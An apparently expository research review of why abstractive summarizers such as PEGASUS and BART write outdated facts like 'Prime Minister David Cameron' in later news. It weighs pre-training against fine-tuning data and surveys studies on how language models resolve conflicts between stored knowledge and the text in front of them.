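A random sample of recent articles would give a better estimate for ordinary news. Cheang and colleagues mention one candidate, a set of 100 CNN and BBC articles from 2022 that Goyal, Li and Durrett collected without looking for changed facts. It is rather small for this purpose, since a true rate of 2% would produce only two outdated summaries on average.

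The TempoSum rate is still the relevant one for some uses. Someone who wants summaries of news about a new government, for example, will mostly read articles like those Cheang and colleagues selected.

### What could the model have known?

The HugeNews articles that Zhang and colleagues used for pre-training end in 2019, so PEGASUS could not have learned from them about events in 2020 or later. Cheang and colleagues conclude that every future article in TempoSum contradicts what the model learned. That conclusion also requires that each article describe the world after a change and that the model learned how things stood just before it. Neither of their two examples fully meets these conditions.

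PEGASUS wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron" when summarizing an article from 2020. Boris Johnson had been prime minister since July 2019, so nothing relevant changed between the end of 2019 and the article's publication. The office next changed hands in September 2022, which is presumably what made it an evolving fact. If PEGASUS's information had been only a few months out of date, it would have named Theresa May, who succeeded Cameron in 2016 and served until 2019.

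The Biden article describes the world after he became president in 2021. But he had stopped being vice president in January 2017, and HugeNews covers 2017 through 2019. A model that was up to date as of 2019 would have identified him as a former vice president.

PEGASUS's training data probably included plenty of text from those years. Zhang and colleagues trained the large version for 500,000 steps on batches of 8,192 documents, or about 4.1 billion documents, enough to go through the 1.5 billion articles in HugeNews more than twice. Training on HugeNews would almost certainly have included many instances of May's name next to "Prime Minister".

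A summarizer can produce an outdated hallucination about a fact that its training text had already corrected, so its cutoff date is a poor guide to which facts it will get wrong. Cutoff dates are also a poor guide to what later models know. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests large language models to find where their knowledge ends, reports that several have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because they learned different things at different stages of training.

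The date rule may also have included articles that contain no conflict. An article from early 2020 about "former Vice President Joe Biden" names both Biden and his old office, so it literally meets the conditions for the future test set, but it agrees with the news of 2019. In other articles, the politician may be so obscure that PEGASUS had never learned an old title. Articles like these probably lower the measured rate, in which case the rate was above 40% on the BBC articles that did contradict what PEGASUS had learned.

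Nobody can check this from the published figures, because they do not separate the articles by politician or by the date of the change. Cheang and colleagues released the four test sets, but the release does not list the annotators' labels. The PEGASUS models are also public, so another team could generate the summaries again and label them. The team could first test whom the model associates with each office, to find which articles contradict the model's knowledge.

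### Related tests on models from before 2023

Other researchers have tested summarizers of the same generation for similar errors, though not by counting expired facts in later articles. All the tests used English text.

The earliest study, *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), measured overall summary quality. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on news summaries from one period and tested it on articles from another. They grouped articles from 2009 to 2016 into two-year periods and kept the amount of training data roughly constant. For each step between the training and test periods, the model lost about 1.4 points of ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words a summary shares with the reference in the same order.

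An outdated job title barely lowers a ROUGE-L score. Suppose the reference is "President Joe Biden has signed executive orders to speed up vaccine distribution", which has 12 words. A summary that adds "Vice" at the front keeps all 12 in order, so its recall is 12/12, its precision is 12/13, and its score is 96. A summary that gets every fact right in different words would score much lower. The 1.4 points could reflect new topics, new vocabulary or a change in how editors write summaries, and they don't measure how many facts were out of date.

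Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, also used swapped names, this time in summarization. They tested PEGASUS and BART on XSum and CNN/DailyMail articles on any topic. Unlike Cheang and colleagues, they also checked what knowledge the model had stored. In one version of the test, they gave the pre-trained model an empty document, consisting of a single period, and the start of the reference summary. If the model still gave a high probability to the next name in the summary, that probability must have come from its stored knowledge or the summary's opening words. The test included only names whose probability was above a set threshold, which were about 10% of the examples when they tuned the threshold.

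They then replaced the name throughout the article and the reference summary and measured the loss of probability:

loss = P(original name | original article) − P(new name | altered article)

With ordinary fine-tuning, PEGASUS lost between 0.55 and 0.63 on XSum and between 0.24 and 0.30 on CNN/DailyMail. The loss was larger when the new name was a less plausible replacement. The two datasets rank in the same order as in TempoSum, but the gap is about twofold instead of tenfold. The measures are not equivalent, because a name can lose a lot of probability and still be the most probable option.

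One of Song and colleagues' examples also shows the weakness of swapping names. In an article about a Canadian woman arrested for insulting the president, they changed the country from Turkey to Portballintrae, a village in Northern Ireland. BART's summary referred to "the president of Turkey". But the altered article still mentioned the Turkish town of Kars and President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, so many people would have written "Turkey" too.

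Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country, but left the stated nationality unchanged. For example, they renamed the French sprinter Antoine Richard "Naoki Tsukahara" and kept the description "a former athlete from France". In BART's summary, he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father. The next table shows how often the XSum versions of BART and PEGASUS replaced the stated nationality with the one the new name suggested, grouped by the region the name came from.

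| | American names | European names | Asian names | African names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.83% | 13.08% | 27.10% | 3.66% |
| PEGASUS | 0.62% | 1.37% | 4.57% | 1.60% |

These errors are not outdated hallucinations, because a French sprinter with a Japanese name was never Japanese. They also don't seem to come from memorized facts about the people whose names Ladhak and colleagues borrowed. With names from outside Wikipedia, BART still made the error for 26% of Chinese and 32% of Vietnamese names, compared with 4% of German and 2% of French names. *AdvSumm* (2025) ran the same kind of test on BART as a baseline for a new training method, and the standard model again had high error rates for Asian countries.

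The low rates for PEGASUS are surprising, since the same XSum version wrote outdated hallucinations in about 40% of the BBC summaries. Ladhak and colleagues attribute the low rates to copying. The passages PEGASUS copied from the biographies averaged about eight words, compared with two for BART, and a model that copies "from France" from the source gets the country right. A Wikipedia introduction may be easier for PEGASUS to copy from than a BBC article whose opening sentence is missing. If so, its error rate depends on the kind of text as well as the kind of fact, and the BBC figure is not a reliable guide to how the same model would perform on an encyclopedia.

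## Does the old knowledge come from pre-training or from fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning data alone can make a summarizer write outdated facts. It is less clear whether pre-training makes the problem worse. Cheang and colleagues conclude that it does, because PEGASUS wrote outdated hallucinations in its summaries of future BBC articles more often than a Transformer without pre-training. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

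### PEGASUS and a Transformer without pre-training

The Transformer started from random weights and learned only from the fine-tuning examples. The table gives both models' results on the future articles, as published percentages and the counts they imply.

| Articles and error | PEGASUS | Transformer without pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, outdated | 39.81% (43 of 108) | 33.33% (36 of 108) |
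| CNN, outdated | 3.94% (5 of 127) | 4.72% (6 of 127) |
| BBC, non-verifiable | 24.07% (26 of 108) | 67.59% (73 of 108) |
| CNN, non-verifiable | 4.72% (6 of 127) | 26.77% (34 of 127) |

On the BBC articles, PEGASUS wrote seven more outdated summaries than the Transformer, a difference of 6.5 percentage points. If the two sets of summaries were independent samples and pre-training had no effect, a difference this large or larger would occur about 30% of the time (p ≈ 0.3). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +19 points, so pre-training could raise the rate a lot or lower it slightly. On the CNN articles, the Transformer wrote one more outdated summary than PEGASUS.

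The samples were probably not independent, because both models seem to have summarized the same 108 articles. McNemar's test suits this situation. It uses only the articles on which the models differ. If PEGASUS alone wrote an outdated fact for b articles and the Transformer alone did so for c articles, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

From the totals, b − c is 7, but Cheang and colleagues do not report b and c separately. In an exact version of the test, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the models differed on nine articles or fewer, which is unlikely for two models whose summaries were otherwise so different. With independent samples, annotators would need to label about 860 articles per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.5 points. TempoSum contains 2,260 future BBC articles, which is enough for both samples.

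Even a clear difference might not be due to pre-training, because Cheang and colleagues used the large version of PEGASUS but a smaller, base-size Transformer. In the question-answering tests with swapped names, larger models gave the memorized answer more often on familiar questions, so size might explain some of the difference.

The labels may also miss some of the Transformer's outdated facts. Annotators were told to mark ungrammatical or senseless summaries as non-verifiable, and they gave that label to 73 of the Transformer's 108 BBC summaries. They labeled 36 as outdated, so at least one summary received both labels. But if annotators sometimes marked a garbled summary only as non-verifiable when it also contained an old title, the Transformer's true rate of outdated summaries is higher than 33%.

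Both problems would make pre-training look more harmful than it is. However, pre-training could add old facts while making the model better at reading the article. The comparison measures only the net of these two effects, so a difference near zero would not show that PEGASUS learned no outdated facts in pre-training.

### Outdated facts from the fine-tuning data

The Transformer's 36 outdated summaries are stronger evidence than the seven-summary difference. A model with no pre-training can only have learned who held which office from its fine-tuning data. For the BBC articles, that data was XSum, which has 204,045 training examples according to *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). In a few of the 36, an invented detail may have matched the past by coincidence, but a model is unlikely to pair a politician with a former office by accident a third of the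 time.

The outdated rate also differs much more between the two publishers than between the two models. PEGASUS's rate was 36 points higher on the BBC articles than on the CNN articles, and the Transformer's was 29 points higher. Cheang and colleagues attribute this difference to the fine-tuning data, since XSum's reference summaries often contain information that the articles lack. But the test articles changed along with the fine-tuning data, so part of the difference could come from the articles. Running the CNN/DailyMail versions of both models on the BBC articles would show how much.

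### Reference summaries with missing names

XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source, so a name that appears only in the opening sentence is missing from the source. For *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021), Tejaswin, Naik and Liu read 200 examples from each of three datasets. They labeled an example "Entity Missing" if the summary contained a name, date, event or similar item that was not in the source, and "Evidence Missing" if it relied on some other idea that was not there. About 54% of the XSum examples had one of these faults, compared with 18% of the CNN/DailyMail examples.

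Other estimates for XSum vary because they count different things. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the 500 reference summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated and found that 35.9% added an unsupported named entity and 18.2% an unsupported number or quantity. Cao and colleagues searched the whole training set for entities that did not appear in the source and flagged about 150,000 examples, leaving about 50,000. Their figure is probably higher because text matching also flags harmless differences, such as a full name where the article has only a surname. None of the three studies counted people separately from places and organizations.

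About 30% of the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail also contain entities or numbers that do not appear in that form in the article, according to *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021). Some of these can be inferred from the article, while others require background knowledge.

Suppose a 2015 training article mentions only "the prime minister", but its reference summary begins "Prime Minister David Cameron". For each word of the reference, the model incurs a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that word. The loss for "Cameron" is 4.6 when the model gives that word a probability of 0.01 and 0.1 when the probability is 0.90. The article does not contain the name, so the model can reduce this loss only by learning to associate the name with the office. If it then uses that association to add Cameron's name to a summary of a 2020 article, it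 produces an outdated hallucination.

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, followed this process in BART and PEGASUS. They saved each model at ten stages of fine-tuning, had it summarize 800 articles at each stage, and used an automatic detector to look for factual errors. The models mostly copied from the source at first, and on XSum they gradually made more errors as training went on, though the researchers had expected fewer. For example, one XSum article describes a suspect package at an MP's offices. The model soon learned to predict "package", which is in the article, but learned "Party", which the reference summary adds, only later and with less confidence. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) describes the same problem and adds that a model can completely forget the factual behavior it learned in pre-training.

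Cao and colleagues varied the share of flagged examples while keeping the size of the training set fixed. The more flagged examples they included, the fewer factual entities the model wrote. But the model trained only on flagged examples still wrote 7,358 entities that were not in the source and that an automatic classifier judged true. XSum's test articles come from the same years as its training articles, so a name from memory is often right.

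These studies show that fine-tuning can teach a model to add names that the article lacks, but not where the model learned those names. For example, PEGASUS could learn from XSum that a summary should name the prime minister, but take the name itself from its pre-training text.

Missing names are probably not the only cause, either. Cheang and colleagues' study included ENT, a modified PEGASUS trained on a version of XSum filtered so that every entity in a reference summary also appears in the article. ENT still wrote outdated hallucinations in 44.44% of its summaries of future BBC articles (48 of 108), slightly more than the ordinary PEGASUS. ENT also has an added copying mechanism, so the result does not isolate the effect of the filter. But even when an article from 2015 names Cameron, training rewards a model for supplying his name from memory as well as for copying it.

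### "Prime Minister David Cameron" in 2020

The best-known BBC example fits this explanation. In the 2020 article, the prime minister speaks in the House of Commons two days after announcing a lockdown. Boris Johnson appears in a separate sentence, where he is "stuck in between two groups". From the excerpts that Cheang and colleagues print, a reader has to infer that Johnson is the prime minister. PEGASUS instead wrote that "Prime Minister David Cameron has defended the government's response".

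Cheang and colleagues attribute this error to the fine-tuning data. They argue that PEGASUS learned a "spurious correlation" from XSum, where Cameron's name often appears with "Prime Minister". The example therefore does little to support their claim about pre-training.

PEGASUS was also not simply repeating the latest news in its training data, since Cameron left office in 2016 and HugeNews runs to 2019. The next table shows the share of each dataset's period that fell under each prime minister, assuming both datasets cover full calendar years.

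| Prime minister | XSum (2010–2017) | HugeNews (2013–2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Brown | 4% | 0% |
| David Cameron | 77% | 50% |
| Theresa May | 18% | 43% |
| Boris Johnson | 0% | 6% |

Cameron was in office for most of XSum's years, while HugeNews is split almost evenly between him and May. A model that picked an old name in proportion to these shares would choose Cameron only about one and a half times as often if it had learned from XSum rather than HugeNews. A model that always chose the most common name would pick Cameron from either dataset. The error is therefore better evidence against the newest pre-training text as its source than against pre-training as a whole. Counting how often PEGASUS wrote "Cameron" and "May" across many articles would be more informative.

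In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) measured how strongly a model associated David Cameron with the title "prime minister". They gave a version of BART, fine-tuned on XSum, an article about the 2016 London mayoral election in which "the prime minister" speaks at a rally. The model's summary began "David Cameron", which was correct at the time. They then hid the article and gave the model only the first word of its summary, "David". The probability of "Cameron" as the next word was 0.01. When they revealed a single word of the article, "minister", the probability rose to 0.90.

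In this test, the only visible word was "minister", so the model couldn't have read Cameron's name. It had learned to predict "Cameron" from "minister" and "David". The same association would make "Cameron" likely in a summary of a 2020 article that mentions a minister, if the model had already written "David". The test does not show when BART learned the association, since it could have done so from either its pre-training text or XSum.

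Xu and Durrett also tried to trace the origins of a larger set of word choices. They compared the full summarizer with two models run without the article: the original BART and the version fine-tuned on XSum. They took it as a sign of bias from pre-training if only the original BART matched the full summarizer, and of bias from fine-tuning if only the fine-tuned version did. On XSum, 2.5% of word choices fell into the pre-training group and 2.1% into the fine-tuning group. Proper names made up 37% of the first group but only 16% of the second, so pre-training may matter more for names than for word choices overall. Some of the fine-tuning group came from stock phrases, such as "in our series of letters from African journalists", which opens about 0.5% of XSum summaries.

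But these percentages do not measure outdated hallucinations. In the Cameron example, the model needed the word "minister" to predict the name, so Xu and Durrett's method counts the name as a choice that depends on the article. About 70% of word choices fell into that group, which can include both names the model copied from the article and names it remembered because of a title in the article.

### What pre-training improves

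Pre-training greatly reduced other errors, whatever its effect on outdated facts. On the future BBC articles, 24.07% of PEGASUS's summaries had non-verifiable hallucinations, compared with 67.59% of the Transformer's. On the future CNN articles, the rates were 4.72% and 26.77%. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The gaps were similarly large on the older articles, where the rates were 21.36% and 82.52% for the BBC and 7.89% and 28.07% for CNN. PEGASUS also produced significantly fewer hallucinations overall on the future articles. An editor who chose the Transformer to avoid outdated facts would get many more nonsensical and invented statements, with only a small and uncertain reduction in outdated ones.

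Chen and colleagues found a related difference between two of the older models that Maynez and colleagues had tested. Of the Transformer's summaries that contained hallucinations, 80% had a wrong entity or quantity when the model was not pre-trained, compared with 57% for its pre-trained counterpart. But when they tried to correct hallucinated names by swapping in names from the article, the pre-trained models were the most likely to have written something that had no replacement there. Chen and colleagues suspected that these additions came from pre-training.

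Cheang and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps because a model learns general features of language and lasting facts, such as that London is the capital of the United Kingdom. Facts may account for less of the benefit than one would expect. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, pre-trained a small T5 model on random strings of made-up words such as "aaa" and "baa", which contain no facts. Its pre-training tasks were simple, such as copying marked sentences or finding the largest number in a text. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from CNN/DailyMail, it scored 35.2 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. The same model without pre-training scored 9.9, and the standard T5, pre-trained on real text, scored 39.4.

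The benefit was smaller on XSum, where the scores were 20.4 with nonsense text, 15.5 without pre-training and 29.2 for the standard T5. Word overlap does not show whether a summary is accurate, and a model trained on real news may predict some of XSum's missing names more easily. But the results suggest that, at least on CNN/DailyMail, much of what a summarizer gains from pre-training is skill at handling text, which a model could in principle have without storing facts such as who was prime minister in 2015.

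### How to separate the two sources

The closest existing experiment varied the dates of both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pre-trained four models with 1.5 billion weights on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They then fine-tuned each model separately on news summaries from several periods between 2009 and 2016 and tested each fine-tuned version on every period. The models lost an average of 2.91 points of ROUGE-L for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test articles, and 0.73 points for each year between the pre-training data and the test articles.

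The individual scores also depended more on the date of the fine-tuning data than on the date of the pre-training text. On the newest test articles, the model with pre-training text up to 2013 scored 25.7 after fine-tuning on summaries from the same period as the test, but 14.9 after fine-tuning on summaries from the period before. With the newest fine-tuning data, the score stayed between 25.2 and 26.2 whatever the date of the pre-training text. Luu and colleagues had found much the same with GPT-2. After fine-tuning on summaries from 2009–2010, the model scored 29.0 on articles from 2015–2016. Extra pre-training on news from 2015–2016 before the fine-tuning left the score almost unchanged, at 28.9.

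Fine-tuning dates clearly matter more than pre-training dates for overall summary quality, but a wrong title barely changes ROUGE-L, which also reflects changes in style. A web collection that ends in 2022 still contains many pages from when Cameron was in office, so newer pre-training text does not remove the old association.

A direct test would pre-train models of the same size on text from separate periods and count which outdated names each model writes. For example, the models could all summarize the same articles from 2020 about Prime Minister Boris Johnson. The table shows which outdated name each model should tend to write if the name comes only from pre-training or only from fine-tuning.

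| Pre-training text | Fine-tuning articles | If pre-training supplies the name | If fine-tuning supplies the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 2013–2015 | Cameron | Cameron |
| 2017–2018 | 2013–2015 | May | Cameron |
| 2013–2015 | 2017–2018 | Cameron | May |
| Nonsense words | 2013–2015 | No consistent name | Cameron |

The second and third rows matter most because the two explanations predict different names there. A mixture of "Cameron" and "May" would suggest that both stages contribute. The test should cover many offices, since "Prime Minister David Cameron" may be an unusually strong association. Researchers could also repeat the test with fine-tuning examples whose reference summaries contain only names from the article. If the models then wrote fewer old names, but the choice between "Cameron" and "May" still depended on the pre-training text, fine-tuning would be teaching the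 models to add names they had learned in pre-training.

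## How does stored knowledge override the text in front of the model?

A summarizer writes an outdated fact when training has made the old words so probable that the source article does not lower their probability enough to prevent the error. This can happen even when the article has a large effect on the model's predictions.

### The contest in log-odds

When a model is about to write either an old title or a new one, the log-odds measure how far one is ahead of the other. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

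log-odds = ln(probability of old title / probability of new title)

A positive number means that the old title is more probable, and zero means a tie. The source then enters as an addition:

log-odds with source = log-odds without source + shift caused by the source

In an invented example, a summarizer has written "Joe Biden," and will continue with either "Vice President" or "President". Without an article, "Vice President" leads by 2.5 in log-odds, which makes it about 12 times as probable. An article about President Biden shifts the log-odds by 2.0 towards "President". "Vice President" still leads by 0.5, so its probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. A model that picks the more probable title will write the outdated one.

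The next table keeps the initial lead of 2.5 and varies the effect of the article.

| Shift towards "President" | Remaining lead of "Vice President" | Probability of "Vice President" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no article) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 5.0 | −2.5 | 0.08 |

The formula is true by definition, because the shift is the difference between the two log-odds. Researchers can measure both log-odds by running a model with and without the source, and some methods for reducing hallucinations do this for every word. Using the formula as an explanation also requires evidence about what makes each term large or small.

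The shift can also favor the old fact. PEGASUS wrote the title before the name in "Vice President Joe Biden", and without the article, nothing would have led it to write about Biden. The article's mentions of his name made both of his titles more probable, and only the words about his new office favored "President" over "Vice President". Such a cue can be strong. In Xu and Durrett's test on BART, revealing the word "minister" shifted the log-odds of "Cameron" against all other words by 6.8.

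Sometimes a model finds its stored answer and the passage's answer almost equally likely. In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) replaced the answer in a passage with another name and asked models to choose between the two. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave them almost equal probabilities, so a small change in the passage could have decided which one it chose.

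### What gives the old fact an advantage

Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where a researcher can ask for a single fact and check in advance what the model has memorized. Four conditions matter for summaries.

The old title should have a larger initial lead if it often appeared with the person's name in the training text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Of these, 17 gave the remembered capital clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. The pattern disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, perhaps because models trained on far more text store even rare facts firmly. They measured how common each country's name was, which is only a rough guide to how often it appeared next to its capital.

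Larger models relied on memory more overall, partly because smaller models had stored less knowledge. Several of the smaller models could not name any book's author without help, so they had no stored answer to conflict with a false statement about an author.

How plainly the source states the new fact also matters. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, the probability of the stated answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. But inserting a Wikipedia description of the country, with its capital removed, between the claim and the question made the stated capital less probable in Pythia, a family of research models. A news article with many paragraphs about Biden and only a few words about his office can resemble this second case.

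Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage also made models more likely to answer from it. Repetition worked about as well as adding an explanation of why the passage was right, or better. A model should therefore be less likely to give Biden an outdated title if the article calls him "President" in every other paragraph than if it does so once.

**Models may favor stored knowledge more when they have to combine facts.** In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, another open Meta model, on passages with altered facts. When one fact answered the question, the model gave the remembered answer about 1.5 times as often as the altered one. The ratio was 1.7 when it had to combine facts, and 3.0 when it had to combine several altered ones. In that last group, about 82% of its answers matched neither the remembered nor the altered answer, so many of the failures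 were probably reasoning errors. The 2020 article about Boris Johnson required a similar combination of facts.

The source has a much stronger effect on a summary when the model copies its wording. Once the model has copied several words of a sentence, the next word of that sentence becomes very probable, and an outdated title becomes unlikely. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that conflicts barely affected copying. But if an article states only that Biden "took office in January", the model has to supply the title itself.

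Evidence from summarization supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Copying may explain why PEGASUS made fewer nationality errors than BART, and may partly explain why it wrote fewer outdated facts about CNN articles than about BBC articles.

Training after pre-training can also change how often a model favors memory over the source. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the finished Qwen3 models chose the remembered answer less often than the versions with only general pre-training, by about 13 percentage points. For the "Instruct" versions of Ministral 3, the rate rose by about 21 points. Fine-tuning on XSum could also make a model rely more on memory, because it trains the model to match reference summaries containing names that the article lacks.

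### Why studies disagree about memory and context

*Conflicts in Texts* describes disagreement over whether models favor memory or context. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how researchers created the conflict between the two and what else they put in the prompt.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of creating a conflict. They first asked eight models to answer questions from memory and write a passage supporting each answer. In one version, they swapped the answer in that passage for another name, as Longpre and colleagues had done. This produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." In the other version, ChatGPT wrote a new, coherent passage for the false answer, and the models usually accepted it.

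They then mixed passages that supported the remembered answer with passages that contradicted it. The table shows how often two of the models chose the remembered answer, excluding replies of "uncertain".

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two against memory | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| Two against, one in support | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One against, one in support | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two against, two in support | 63.3% | 75.4% |
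| One against, two in support | 86.2% | 91.0% |

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. That description fits GPT-4, which chose the remembered answer half the time even when two passages contradicted it and only one supported it. It fits ChatGPT less well, because ChatGPT slightly favored the contradicting passage when there was one on each side. The order of the passages also mattered. Google's PaLM 2 chose the remembered answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% of the time when the contradicting passage came first.

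News articles often contain support for both the current fact and the outdated one. An article about President Biden may mention that he was vice president under Barack Obama, which gives the old title some support in the source. A model will find this article harder to summarize correctly than one that mentions only his presidency, even though both articles are accurate.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether conditions like these could reconcile the earlier results. It gave five models a sentence with a false answer, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", and asked who directed the film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models had answered from memory earlier in the conversation, those rates fell to 85% and 84%, and DeepSeek V3 followed the sentence only 53% of the time.

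Once the models had committed to an answer, they were clearly less likely to follow the sentence when its subject was popular. The odds fell by roughly 31% to 40% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the subject's Wikipedia page views. Most of the questions were about films, books and similar works, whose directors and authors do not change. Jeripity Venkata notes that an earlier study, which included changing facts, found that how often a fact changes was a better predictor of resistance to the text than popularity was. Popularity may therefore be a poorer guide to which politicians' titles a model will get wrong.

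Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence every time when instructed to use only the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when instructed to use their own knowledge. A request to summarize an article is much more like the first instruction, so these results suggest that a current model should rarely replace a plainly stated fact with an old one.

But an instruction to use only the source is not always enough. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 still lost 31 points on implausible passages. The two results are compatible because Jeripity Venkata put the answer in one direct sentence, while Sun and colleagues required the model to paraphrase or draw an inference. Summarizing a real article falls somewhere between the two, since the facts are usually plausible but the article may state them indirectly.

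GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error, relying on the passage when told to ignore it and answer from memory. In Sun and colleagues' tests, its accuracy under that instruction fell from 89% with a supporting passage to 34% with a plausible contradicting one. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording a question changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer by as much as 95 percentage points. A single figure for how often a model favors memory therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

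### Attention heads

The same contest is partly visible inside a model. A Transformer processes text in layers, each with two main parts. The attention block brings information from other words to the current position. It consists of several heads, which can each look at different words. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running list of numbers:

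numbers after a layer = numbers before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model turns this list into a score for each possible next word. The difference between two words' scores equals their log-odds, so any block can push the result towards the old word or the new one. But the blocks' effects do not simply add up, because each block also changes the input to later ones.

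In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts responsible for this override in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They chose countries whose capitals the model knew and put a false statement before the question, such as "The capital of France is Rome." The model could answer "Paris" from memory or "Rome" from the context.

They then stopped the final position, where the model predicts its answer, from attending to particular words. Information about the question reached this position in earlier layers than information about the two possible answers. When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, and blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made it less probable. The false statement had therefore helped the model recall the true capital by naming the country, much as an article about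 Biden can lead a model to recall his old title.

Next, Jin and colleagues scored each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads by its effect on the two answers. In the middle and later layers, some heads, which they call memory heads, mainly supported the remembered answer. Others, which they call context heads, mainly supported the answer in the context. To test whether the heads caused the result, they switched off selected heads by setting their output to zero, without retraining the model. The next table shows how often three models gave the answer in the context before and after they switched off heads that worked against it. In the "document" columns, GPT-3.5 had rewritten the one-sentence claim as a longer text.

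| Model | One sentence, before | One sentence, after | Document, before | Document, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.8% | 68.9% | 52.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-J | 62.5% | 99.3% | 56.9% | 98.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 97.4% | 4.0% | 73.4% |

Across eight models, switching off the heads that favor memory raised the average use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8% on the one-sentence test. Switching off the heads that favor the prompt raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. These large effects show that a model can fail to use a fact in its prompt even though it has the mechanism to do so.

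Llama 2's low starting figure on documents is surprising. The model used the stated capital about half the time when the claim was one sentence, but almost never when the claim was part of a longer text. All 31 models in Fouilhé and colleagues' study changed in the opposite direction when a longer passage replaced the sentence. A longer source evidently does not always help, but the cause is unclear because Llama 2 was not among those 31 models and the two studies used different passages.

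The labels "memory head" and "context head" may also oversimplify what the heads do. Jin and colleagues selected heads using questions about capitals, then switched off the same heads for questions about languages, countries and continents. This usually worked, but GPT-J's use of context on continents rose only from 57% to 65%. Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict. However, *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that finding different heads for different kinds of facts does not prove that the model handles each kind separately.

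A related problem arises when the training text contains both the old fact and the new one. PEGASUS's training text probably described both David Cameron and Theresa May as prime minister, so its stored facts could conflict even before it processed the article. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between stored facts, using artificial biographies and real examples. Changing the output of selected heads made models give a chosen version of the artificial facts in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. These heads were again mostly in the last layers.

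### What may not apply to summarizers

All these experiments on attention heads used short factual prompts rather than summaries. The answer to a question about France's capital is the disputed fact itself, while a summary may mention Biden's title only in passing. Each word in a summary also depends on the words the model has already written. After "David", "Cameron" is much more likely to come next than "Johnson", so an early word can lead the model to repeat the old fact.

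The models also differ in architecture. PEGASUS and BART have an encoder that reads the article and a separate decoder that writes the summary, with additional attention heads in the decoder that attend to the encoded article. GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama process the prompt and the answer in a single stack of layers. PEGASUS may have heads with similar functions, but researchers could not assume that they are in the same places or that switching them off would leave its summaries fluent. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads they studied may have other functions and that removing them may harm the model's other abilities.

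### Feed-forward layers

Feed-forward blocks are the other likely source of old facts, since earlier research found that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. Huang and colleagues measured how many feed-forward units were active in Llama 3 8B when the model's answer from memory agreed with the passage and when it contradicted the passage. In some of the middle and later layers, more units were active when the two contradicted each other.

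This comparison alone does not show that the extra activity caused the errors. The model's memory was right in the first group and wrong in the second, so the activity could partly reflect harder questions. To test for a causal effect, the researchers switched off the feed-forward blocks in the eight layers with the largest difference, which made answers that contradicted the passage less likely.

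They also tried training the model to rely on the passage. Part of this training rewards a gap between two quantities:

ln P(correct answer | question and passage) − ln P(correct answer | question alone)

This is close to the shift in the log-odds formula, but for one answer instead of a pair. The table shows average results over six question sets, on questions where the model's memory contradicted the passage. The unmodified model's figures are calculated from its published scores on each set.

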